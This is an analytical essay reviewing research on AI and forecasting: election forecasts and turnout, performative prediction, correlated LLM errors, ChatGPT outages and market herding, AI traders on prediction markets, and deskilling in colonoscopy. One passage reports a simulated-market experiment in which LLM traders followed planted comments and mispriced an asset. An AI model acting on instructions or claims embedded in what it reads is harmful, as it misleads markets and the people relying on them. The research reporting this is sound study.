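Hillary Clinton's supporters were unusually confident in 2016. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, more than 30% of Democrats expected her to win by quite a bit, the highest proportion in any close election since 2000. People who expect such a result are about 2.5% less likely to vote. The link holds after accounting for their past voting, party and the actual margin, but it may still reflect other differences between people, such as how closely they follow politics.

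Clinton lost Wisconsin by 0.8 points and Michigan by 0.2. With about half the vote, she needed roughly 1.6% more votes to tie in Wisconsin and even fewer in Michigan, so a small fall in turnout among her supporters could have decided both states. But if the forecasts kept the same proportion of each candidate's supporters at home, they didn't change the winner. Westwood and colleagues argue that Democrats were more exposed to the forecasts because the sites that published odds had left-leaning audiences, but we can't infer from this how many people stayed at home.

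Nobody randomly assigned Americans to see or not see the 2016 forecasts, and the polls and most commentators also had Clinton ahead. That means we can't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of everything else that made her victory look likely. *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast* concedes that the researchers' work cannot definitively show whether forecasts decided the election.

Expectations about who would win may also have affected voters by influencing officials. FBI director James Comey said he was certain Clinton would win, and that this was why he told Congress he was reopening the investigation into her emails. Anyone reading the polls could have reached the same conclusion, so this isn't evidence about forecasting models in particular.

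### Close races and real turnout

*One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether telling people that a race is close makes them more likely to vote, as it should if high odds keep people at home because the race looks decided. Voters saw polls that suggested either a close race or a clear lead. The polls changed their beliefs about the race but not their turnout. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between the polls people received and whether they voted. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls changed people's beliefs.

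Other experiments did find an effect. Westwood and colleagues cite one in which telephone calls describing a closer race raised turnout among the people who answered, while postcards had no effect, perhaps because few people read them. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) argue that some earlier experiments did not separate the effect of closeness from the effect of how the appeal to vote was worded. Their own messages about close races raised turnout.

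The largest effect comes from France, where some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland were released. Westwood and colleagues cite one estimate that this lowered turnout in those territories by 12 percentage points. But exit polls show almost exactly how others have already voted, while an 84% forecast leaves far more doubt. The French result is therefore better evidence that turnout can fall when people are certain of the outcome than that it falls when they see a forecast.

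The null results are also inconclusive. Gerber and colleagues' participants overestimated the chance of a very close election even after seeing the polls, so many may still have thought their votes could matter. Published odds of 95% might remove that belief even if a ten-point polling lead does not. There seems to be no field experiment in which researchers showed a forecast's odds to randomly chosen voters and then checked official records to see who voted.

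### The case for publishing odds

Forecasters argue that quantitative models avoid common errors of punditry, such as choosing the most surprising poll to make a race look exciting. Odds also show whether a five-point lead is secure or uncertain, which a vote share alone cannot show. Westwood and his colleagues accept both advantages.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood reply that this defence needs strong evidence that the models perform well, and that such evidence is lacking. National elections are too rare to provide it quickly. I think the defence is stronger as an argument about communication. Readers who see only a forecast vote share, such as 55%, badly underestimate the favourite's chances of winning, and a forecaster who knows this and withholds the odds leaves them with a false impression.

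A better display might give people the odds without suggesting a landslide. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a working forecast site for the 2022 governors' races and recruited 1,327 people in 15 states. The site randomly assigned each returning visitor one of four displays. In Georgia, for example, the forecast gave the Republican Brian Kemp a 73% chance of winning.

| Display | How it presented a forecast |
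|---|---|
| Single dot plot | 100 dots, each one possible result, on one scale |
| Double dot plot | A separate set of dots for each candidate |
| Double intervals | Shaded bars with each candidate's likely range of vote shares |
| Plinko | An animation of balls bouncing down a pegboard into a pile |

In one comparison, people who saw the double intervals rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% credible interval 0.31 to 1.30) than people who saw the single dot plot. They also mentioned more often that their vote might matter. This may be because two overlapping ranges make a race look closer than a count of 73 wins in 100 does.

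Yang and colleagues didn't ask about voting intentions until people had seen a forecast. Their experiment can therefore compare ways of displaying forecasts, but it can't show whether seeing a forecast made people more or less likely to vote than seeing none. Participants were also unusually active voters, with 77% saying they had voted, compared with turnout of about 46%.

People's comments show why forecasts might have little average effect on turnout even if they change many individual decisions. Before the election, 29% said they would vote regardless or decide for other reasons. Some thought that seeing their candidate ahead could discourage voting (9%), but nearly as many thought it could encourage it (7%). For a candidate who was behind, 6% expected discouragement and 9% encouragement.

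People trusted the forecasts more after seeing them, and their trust rose again in states where the favourite won. The favourite lost in only one of the 15 states, Nevada, and trust there was lower than the researchers estimated it would have been after a correct forecast. People judged a probabilistic forecast by a single outcome, as they did in the experiments on algorithm aversion.

Designers still have little evidence on how best to display forecasts. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, found that plain text and dot plots were among the most reliable displays, but that people's stated trust in a display differed from how they acted on it. FiftyPlusOne, describing the design of its 2026 midterm page, wrote that showing uncertainty "involves a lot of uncertainty itself".

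### Forecasts that change the result

A forecast is performative if people act on it in ways that change the outcome. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. In 1954, Herbert Simon answered a version of the argument about election forecasts. He considered a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the candidate who is ahead, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards the one who is behind.

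Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain Simon's reasoning with a response function R, where R(p) is the result when a forecaster publishes p. A forecast comes true if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must come true. This is because the result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point in that range.

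Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50% in a published forecast moves the result by 0.2 points.

| How voters react | Result if the forecaster publishes 52% | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 52% | 52% |
| Bandwagon effect | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| Underdog effect | 51.6% | 51.7% |

A forecaster who knows how voters react to forecasts can publish a number that allows for the reaction. This may be impossible if a small change in the forecast makes the vote share jump. For example, no published number can be correct if a candidate gets 52% whenever the forecast is 50% or lower, because her worried supporters turn out, and 49% whenever it is higher.

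*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing partly at random. In the example, the forecaster could publish 50% a third of the time and slightly above 50% the rest of the time. The results would average 50%, matching the forecasts. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can learn such a rule without knowing R, by publishing forecasts and observing what follows. But the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so the method is little help with presidential elections.

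An accurate private forecast of a candidate's odds can become wrong once the public sees it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a model in which near-certain forecasts make a race closer, as would happen if the favourite's supporters stayed at home. In that model, if a candidate has a 90% chance of winning without a published forecast, publishing that figure cuts the chance to about 64%. A published forecast of about 78% would be accurate, because the candidate's chance would then also be about 78%. No experiment has found a reaction nearly as strong as the one in this model.

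A forecast that comes true may still be a bad one. In an extreme case, voters would make any published odds come true. A forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 90% would then both be perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.09. The second would score better only by making elections more one-sided. Perdomo warns that calibration can't rule out such results, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving a score "steering", as opposed to learning.

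Evidence on real voters points more often to bandwagon effects than to underdog effects. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* used a survey experiment and found a bandwagon effect but not an underdog effect. Pons and Tricaud studied 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections and found that candidates' published rankings affected both strategic voting and voters' wish to back a winner, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Bandwagon and underdog effects can also coexist. According to *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, people join a bandwagon as a mental shortcut and support an underdog out of concern for fairness.

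### Market odds, chatbots and simulated polls

News organisations now show prediction-market odds as well as polls. These odds often appear without an expected vote share, the format that confused people most in Westwood and colleagues' survey. Of the people who saw only the odds, 8.6% gave a vote share close to the odds, compared with 2.1% of those who also saw an expected vote share.

Market odds can also make a race look more decided than a model does. Two days before the 2026 vote, Kalshi's odds for the Democrat in Ohio's Senate race were at least 13 points higher than Decision Desk HQ's. If the result of the voting game carried over to Ohio, a 13-point difference would lower turnout by about two points. But no study has measured whether market odds in the news change who votes or how they vote. *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, written well before today's markets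 became popular, suggested that such odds might create a bandwagon effect.

Voters can also ask a chatbot who will win. The answer may repeat published forecasts, as Wheeler's informal test suggested, and so expose people to forecasts they would not otherwise see. Unlike a chart, a chatbot can explain that an 84% chance of winning doesn't mean 84% of the vote. It may also make people more confident about the result, as LLMs did in some of the experiments on other subjects. Researchers have not yet measured how a chatbot's election forecast affects turnout or vote choice.

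Simulated polls raise a different problem because they can look more accurate than they are. To make one, someone gives an LLM thousands of invented voter profiles, asks how each person would vote, and adds up the answers. With 10,000 simulated voters, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1 point, or a standard error of half a point. A 52% share would then imply near-certain victory. But the formula covers only the random variation in which profiles are drawn. If the LLM is wrong about how some group will vote, adding more simulated members of that group repeats the error. There is also no study of how voters react to simulated polls, or of whether they treat them differently from polls of real people.

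## What happens when many people use the same forecasts?

People who take their forecasts from the same source share its mistakes, so averaging their views corrects fewer errors. LLMs from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so consulting a second or third one adds less information than it seems to. Shared forecasts may already affect stock prices. When ChatGPT has an outage during trading hours, people trade fewer American shares and prices move less. Researchers disagree about whether this is because investors stop following the same advice or because they lose a good source of information.

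### Why averages beat individuals

Suppose two people forecast an event that then happens, one at 60% and the other at 90%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the difference between each forecast and the average. If both people had said 75%, averaging their forecasts would not have improved the score.

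Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), the p's are n individual forecasts and p̄ is their average, then

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the forecasters' average error, and the second is how much they disagree. More disagreement helps only if the average error rises by less, so adding random guesses to a crowd doesn't help.

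Over many questions, the benefit depends on how far the errors cancel. If n unbiased forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

forecasters whose errors are unrelated. This is the same formula that reduced 435 House races to about five.

| Forecasters | Effective number, r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 |
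|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.3 |

A group's average forecast can become less accurate even when every member's own forecast becomes more accurate. Suppose a hundred analysts forecast the oil price, each with an error spread of 20 dollars, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The average of their forecasts has an error spread of 9.1 dollars. If they all copy a model with an error spread of 10 dollars, each analyst's error spread halves, but the group's average is now the model's forecast, so its error spread rises to 10 dollars. An analyst who cares only about their own accuracy has no reason to stop copying.

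The group would do better to keep both sources. If the model's errors are unrelated to the analysts', the best combination of the model's forecast and the analysts' average has a spread of 6.7 dollars. This requires collecting the analysts' forecasts before they see the model's.

### Do different LLMs make the same mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background but couldn't search for news. Spiro took each forecast minus the outcome as the error and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 forecasters. (Spiro's paper gives about 1.3.)

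Because the events had already happened, the models may have learned some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty. Without those questions the correlation was 0.78, so knowing answers from training doesn't seem to explain the result.

The correlation still exaggerates how alike the models are, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they share no sources. Suppose 50% is the right probability for every question, and two forecasters miss it by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their errors, measured against the actual outcomes, will still have a correlation of 0.92.

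Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for events that nobody could have foreseen. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, so such events account for at most that much error. The models' shared error was about 0.125 on the same scale, so unforeseeable events can explain at most two-thirds of it. The rest came from things that all three models missed, including news they hadn't seen. All three also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 points on average.

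Spiro says human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make the LLMs' errors three to five times as correlated. But that range comes from a 2014 paper, not from people answering these 568 questions, so the comparison may not be fair. The study also has a single author, and its models are now old.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of LLMs on multiple-choice questions with settled answers, which avoids the problem of unforeseeable events. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

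| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement would occur among people too, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. It is more worrying that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain this, because good models would agree on the right answer and the researchers would count it as a shared error. Accurate models also shared more errors in a third dataset, in which LLMs rated how well job applicants' CVs matched vacancies and the researchers compared those ratings with their own.

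Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee two independent opinions. On the Helm benchmark, when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Aitchison and colleagues studied newer models that received news search results. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. The best combination used two forecasts from an open OpenAI model that the researchers had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points (on a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones 100), even though it was only third best on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 because their forecasts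 were so similar that one could replace the other.

These differences are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They also work for Mantic, which sells AI forecasts. But the result agrees with other research. According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), letting AI models discuss a question made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of one model.

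Someone who asks three chatbots and gets a forecast of 80% from each should be only slightly more confident than after asking one. Disagreement between them is more useful than agreement because it may mean that one forecast accounts for something the others missed.

### Has the human crowd started to copy?

Errors that models share matter more if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

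The crowd moved slightly towards the LLMs' forecasts, but it would have done so without reading them, because people and good models both move towards the truth over time. After Spiro adjusted for movement towards the eventual outcome, the remaining movement was 0.2 points for every ten points between the crowd's forecast and the LLMs' (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

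The timing is a bigger weakness. The second forecast often came only about two months after ChatGPT appeared, and Spiro measured the influence of models that didn't exist yet. Metaculus users were also unlikely to need an LLM's help, as their Brier score was about half that of the best LLM (lower is better). The null result is therefore weak evidence about how less skilled people use today's systems.

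Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's errors followed much the same pattern across subjects as the models'. For example, both overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 points. LLMs may have learned these mistakes from people's writing. If so, an LLM will tend to confirm common prejudices when people use it to check them. But the comparison covers only five subjects, with 16 technology questions from before the release, and the pattern disappeared afterwards.

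### How many investors ask an AI?

Estimates of AI use among retail investors, who are private individuals investing their own money, depend on the survey question. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites surveys in which 19% of retail investors across 13 countries, and 30% in the United States, used AI tools to choose or change investments. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 that put the share above 40%, but these count anyone who uses generative AI to inform investment decisions. The first figures are the better guide to how many people let an AI influence what they buy.

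Neither kind of survey measures how much weight investors give the advice. The broader figure includes both people who ask a chatbot to explain a balance sheet and people who buy whatever it suggests.

Trading records provide some evidence that the advice affects trades. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), retail investors' trades began to follow AI measures of sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and stopped following them when it was unavailable. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls and are mostly professionals, had already traded in line with such measures for years. ChatGPT may therefore have led retail investors to trade in a way that professionals already did.

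### When ChatGPT breaks down

Investors who use ChatGPT differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups can't show how ChatGPT affects their trading. Unexpected outages allow a better comparison because they take the tool away from everyone at times unrelated to the stock market.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by about 10% of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The fall began roughly 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. Volume fell more for companies that had just published news.

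Xiaoxue He studied 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, focusing on retail investors. The outages lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. The study compared trading in 2,340 companies' shares during each outage with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Xiaoxue He |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | 8 | 21 |
| Trading volume | Fell by about 10% | Retail volume fell by 5.6% |
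| How far a trade moves the price | Less | 15% less |
| Volatility of share prices | Fell | Fell by 9% |
| Researchers' explanation | Less trading on good information | Less herding |

The two studies find much the same pattern, that prices move more when ChatGPT is available, but explain it in opposite ways. In one explanation, ChatGPT helps investors understand a company's results quickly, and their trades usefully push the share price towards its new value. In the other, ChatGPT gives thousands of investors the same misleading impression, and their trades push the price in the wrong direction.

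Later prices should distinguish the two cases, because a price change made for a good reason lasts and an overreaction reverses. Xiaoxue He finds that when ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by retail investors was followed by a further fall in the price over the next few minutes and a recovery over the next few days. This pattern weakened or disappeared during outages. The evidence is thin, since most of the differences are significant only at the 10% level and there is no similar reversal after retail investors buy. Cheng and colleagues find that in the long run prices contain more information about companies when investors use generative AI, which supports the explanation that prices move for good reasons.

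Other results in He's study do point towards herding. Shares moved together less during outages, when the strongest common movement explained 11.4% of the variation in returns, compared with 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, while volatility specific to single companies fell by 12.1%. Unrelated mistakes by investors would mostly cancel out across the market.

A 27.5% fall seems too large to be explained by a 5.6% drop in retail trading alone. Professional investors may have stopped trading too, and Cheng and colleagues found larger declines among them than among retail investors. Chance may also have contributed. The 1.56 million observations in He's data come from only 21 outages, and trading tends to slow in all shares at the same time, so the number of independent tests is far closer to 21 than to 1.56 million.

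Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that trading costs rose for Italian shares when Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, as the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Analysts in Italy also published fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. In He's study of American outages, by contrast, the price gap narrowed. Both results could be right, because people have time to change how they work during a ban but not during an outage.

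*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* offers a way to reconcile the findings. In its model, the first investors to use LLMs bring better information to the market, but each additional user adds less information and more of the same error. Prices therefore become more accurate at first and less accurate once too many people use the tools. Nobody knows how many users are too many, but prices in the paper's data adjusted more slowly during ChatGPT outages, which would put the market of that period below that number.

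### What happened to the quantitative funds in August 2007

Quantitative funds choose shares with statistical models. Many buy the shares their models rate as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, so they should profit whether the market rises or falls. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds lost large sums at the same time, although the stock market ended the week little changed.

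Soon afterwards, finance researchers Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Other funds owned many of the same shares, so the sale lowered the value of their holdings. The seller also bought back expensive shares it had bet against, which raised their prices, and other funds that had made the same bets lost money.

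Borrowing turned these losses into more selling. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $400 million to hold $500 million of shares, five times its own money. If the shares fall by 4%, it loses $20 million and now holds $480 million of shares with only $80 million of its own. To get back to five times, it has to sell $80 million of shares, a sixth of what it holds. If ten similar funds do the same, they sell $800 million of the same shares at once, prices fall again, and the funds have to sell more.

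Prices largely recovered on Friday 10 August, which suggests that the models hadn't suddenly become bad at valuing companies. The funds lost money because too many of them had made the same bets with borrowed money, and those that had already sold missed much of the recovery.

Two parts of this story apply to AI forecasts. The funds had built their models separately and kept them secret, but they ended up with similar holdings because they used the same data and much of the same published research. Companies that train separate LLMs on much the same text may get similar results for the same reason. A fund also couldn't discover the danger by testing its own model, because the test wouldn't show how many others were about to make the same trade.

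Most people who consult a chatbot don't invest with borrowed money. A private investor without debts can wait out a 4% loss. Hedge funds, however, often borrow. They are also usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to a founder of Preseen quoted in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A repeat of 2007 is therefore more likely to begin with professional users of AI than with the public.

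### The warnings about herding, and the case against them

Xiaoxue He lists five financial authorities that have warned that generative AI could make investors herd: the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the EU's securities regulator. A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board raised a similar concern. According to the summary in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), financial institutions with similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and depend more on unreliable outputs.

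Ross and colleagues, including Andrew Lo, tested the idea in a simulated market for a single asset. They set the asset's true value at 100, raised it to 120 a third of the way through and cut it to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were LLMs, which received an estimate of the true value, and the rest bought and sold at random.

At first the results contradicted the warnings. The more LLMs took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. When all the traders were LLMs, the price eventually settled within about 1.3 to 2.1 of that value, depending on the model. The LLMs acted alike, but they were right, so they corrected the price faster.

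The researchers then gave every LLM eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. With only LLMs trading, the average gap between price and value became five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% to 68%, 54% and 42% for the three models.

This was a severe test because every comment told the LLMs to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment therefore partly measured whether the models follow instructions in what they read. Real traders would see conflicting news, and when Ross and colleagues used mixed comments, the LLMs still made prices more accurate. But a false story that dominates the news for a day could reach nearly every AI trader at once.

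In a separate test, seven LLMs chose trades in 64 invented situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared the remainder across models. They found that the remainder was more similar among more capable models, whether or not the same company made them. By their figures, averaging the decisions of any number of these models would remove only about half of the variation in the remainder. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than it looks from the reported p-values.

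Critics of the warnings can point out that AI makes information easier to get. If more people can read company accounts and foreign news, prices may reflect facts that the market used to miss. The fall in Italian analysts' output during the ban fits this argument. Xiaoxue He also cites a study by Even-Tov and others, which found that Italian investors' portfolios became riskier during the ban and that their holdings moved together more.

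LLMs may also be less prone to panic than people. In *LLM Trading* (2025), markets of LLM traders kept prices close to an asset's underlying value and had smaller bubbles than markets of human traders. But the LLMs were also more alike, which helps only while they are right. LLMs also do not always trade well. In the auctions in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), groups of LLMs traded less efficiently than groups of people usually do, and the smallest and least capable model came closest to the human result.

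Another argument is that people won't all get the same answer because they ask different questions and supply different data, and prompts clearly do matter. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tried three ways of asking four chatbots about shares. They found recurring faults, such as financial misconceptions and outdated information. They also found that the chatbots could beat the market with guidance and supervision, but few people who ask a chatbot which shares to buy will supply that guidance.

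The outage study by He gives some support to the argument about data, because the signs of overreaction were weaker for companies with a lot of recent news. ChatGPT may have told different users different things about these companies because it had more material to choose from. If so, the risk of herding would be greatest for small companies with little published about them, where a few similar orders also move the price furthest.

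Variety among users can't remove an error that comes from a source they all read. If ten investors use ten different models that all rely on the same false news report about a factory, changing the models won't help. An investor who has visited the factory would be more useful.

Herding can also make a bad forecast look good. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns that when many models trade on the same false signal, their orders can move the price and make the signal seem to work for a while. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. A firm that judges the signal by its recent profits would then trust it more just as it became dangerous.

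### AI traders on prediction markets

An AI trader on a prediction market works much like an AI forecaster, but it also places bets. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test of AI models on Kalshi and Polymarket, the model searches for markets by keyword, trading volume or closing date, researches the question on the web, and buys a contract if its forecast suggests the price is wrong.

There seems to be no reliable figure for AI's current share of the trading. One of Preseen's founders told The Straits Times that AI systems will soon dominate these markets, but his company makes such systems. Total volume can't be used to estimate AI's share either. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of this summer's growth to sports.

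The formula for the effective number of forecasters suggests that if most traders relied on similar LLMs, a simple average of thousands of their forecasts would be little more accurate than one forecast. A market price, however, is not a simple average. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume in the 2024 election markets it studied on Kalshi. These traders bet mostly on Trump and earned the highest returns, while people who traded only once bet mostly on Harris and earned the lowest.

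The returns from one election are weak evidence of ability. The volume figures are more informative, because they show that a small group can set the price. That helps if someone in the group has better information than the AI traders use. Suppose AI traders hold a contract at 60 cents and a local reporter has good reason to think the probability is 50%. A bet against the event costs 40 cents and is worth 50 by her estimate, so she expects to make 10 cents on each contract, less fees. With enough money, she can correct the price even if a thousand identical bots are trading on the same wrong forecast.

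A trader who notices a wrong price may not have enough money to correct it, and she may have to wait months to be paid. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi in which researchers randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets. The effect was still there after 60 days. If real markets can leave a random error uncorrected for that long, they could also fail to correct an error that many AI traders share.

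*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* also reports an experiment on whether AI agents can pool what they know through a prediction market. To do this well, each agent has to infer from the others' trades what they might have learned. The agents had more trouble with this as the situation became more complex, and prices became less accurate. A market made up only of AI traders might therefore fail to use some of the information its traders have, in addition to lacking the information that only people have.

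Some human information still reaches these markets, though not always legally. By mid-May 2026, Kalshi had flagged more than 400 suspicious trades that year, over twice as many as it investigated in all of 2025, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026). A suspicious trade isn't proof of inside knowledge, and the increase partly reflects the growth in trading. But an official who knows about tomorrow's announcement can move a price by trading on information that no AI could find by searching the web.

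The more people rely on prices, the less reason they have to investigate for themselves. The CFA Institute cites Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox that if prices already contained all available information, nobody would pay to collect any. AI forecasters make this problem more pressing because they use market prices as input and then trade on them.

A researcher could test whether prices still contain information that AI forecasts lack. An AI system would forecast hundreds of questions without access to the prices, and the researcher would record each contract's price at the same moment. If averaging the forecasts with the prices gave a clearly better Brier score than the forecasts alone, the prices would contain extra information. ForecastBench's results from August 2026 suggest that they do, at least for ordinary models, which scored little better than a coin flip until they were given the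 market price. These results can't show whether the extra information came from people or from better AI systems that were already trading.

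## Does leaving forecasts to AI weaken people's own judgement?

There seems to be no study of whether people who use AI forecasts become worse at forecasting on their own. In medicine, school mathematics and short online experiments, people often did worse once they lost access to AI. These results suggest that people made less effort or got less practice. There is less evidence that experienced people lose a skill they already have.

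### What a test would have to show

The claim is that people who have used AI for a while forecast worse without it than they would have if they had never used it. Comparing their forecasts before and after isn't enough to test this, because their forecasting would have changed anyway. Suppose an analyst has an average Brier score of 0.22 before she starts using AI, and a slightly better 0.21 when she forecasts alone six months later. If six months of forecasting without AI would have brought her to 0.18, using AI has slowed her improvement.

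Forecasting studies have measured how people forecast while they have access to AI. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, for example, participants could use an LLM for all six questions, and the researchers didn't test them again without it.

If people did forecast worse after losing access to AI, there could be several reasons. Experienced forecasters may have lost a skill, such as judging how far to move from a base rate, which is deskilling in the strict sense. Others may still have the skill but make less effort, guessing instead of looking up similar cases. Beginners who have always had AI may never have learned the skill. Paying a bonus for accuracy should quickly restore effort, but beginners would still need to learn the skill.

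### Doctors who lost their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months afterwards, when the AI was on some days and off on others.

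In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

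The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the heavier workload may have made doctors less thorough. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rates the finding only as a "signal", a label for results from a single study or from designs that leave room for other explanations.

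A Norwegian trial that Sánchez does not assess found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

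| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly five points to a rise of roughly two, so a moderate loss is possible, though probably not one as large as the six-point fall in Poland. The measure would also miss a decline that affected only very small polyps.

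The inexperienced doctors' results look better in the table than they were. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the average mostly reflects the other four. Only two of the seven finished with a higher rate than they started with, and the group's rate hardly changed after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors. These doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases. If they would normally have improved in that time, the AI may have held them back, but we can't tell without a comparison group.

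Reduced effort seems a better explanation for the Polish result than lost skill, though nobody has tested this. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to the AI marking the screen and searched less carefully on days when it was off. The Norwegian doctors lost the AI permanently in the last phase, which gave them more reason to return to their old habits.

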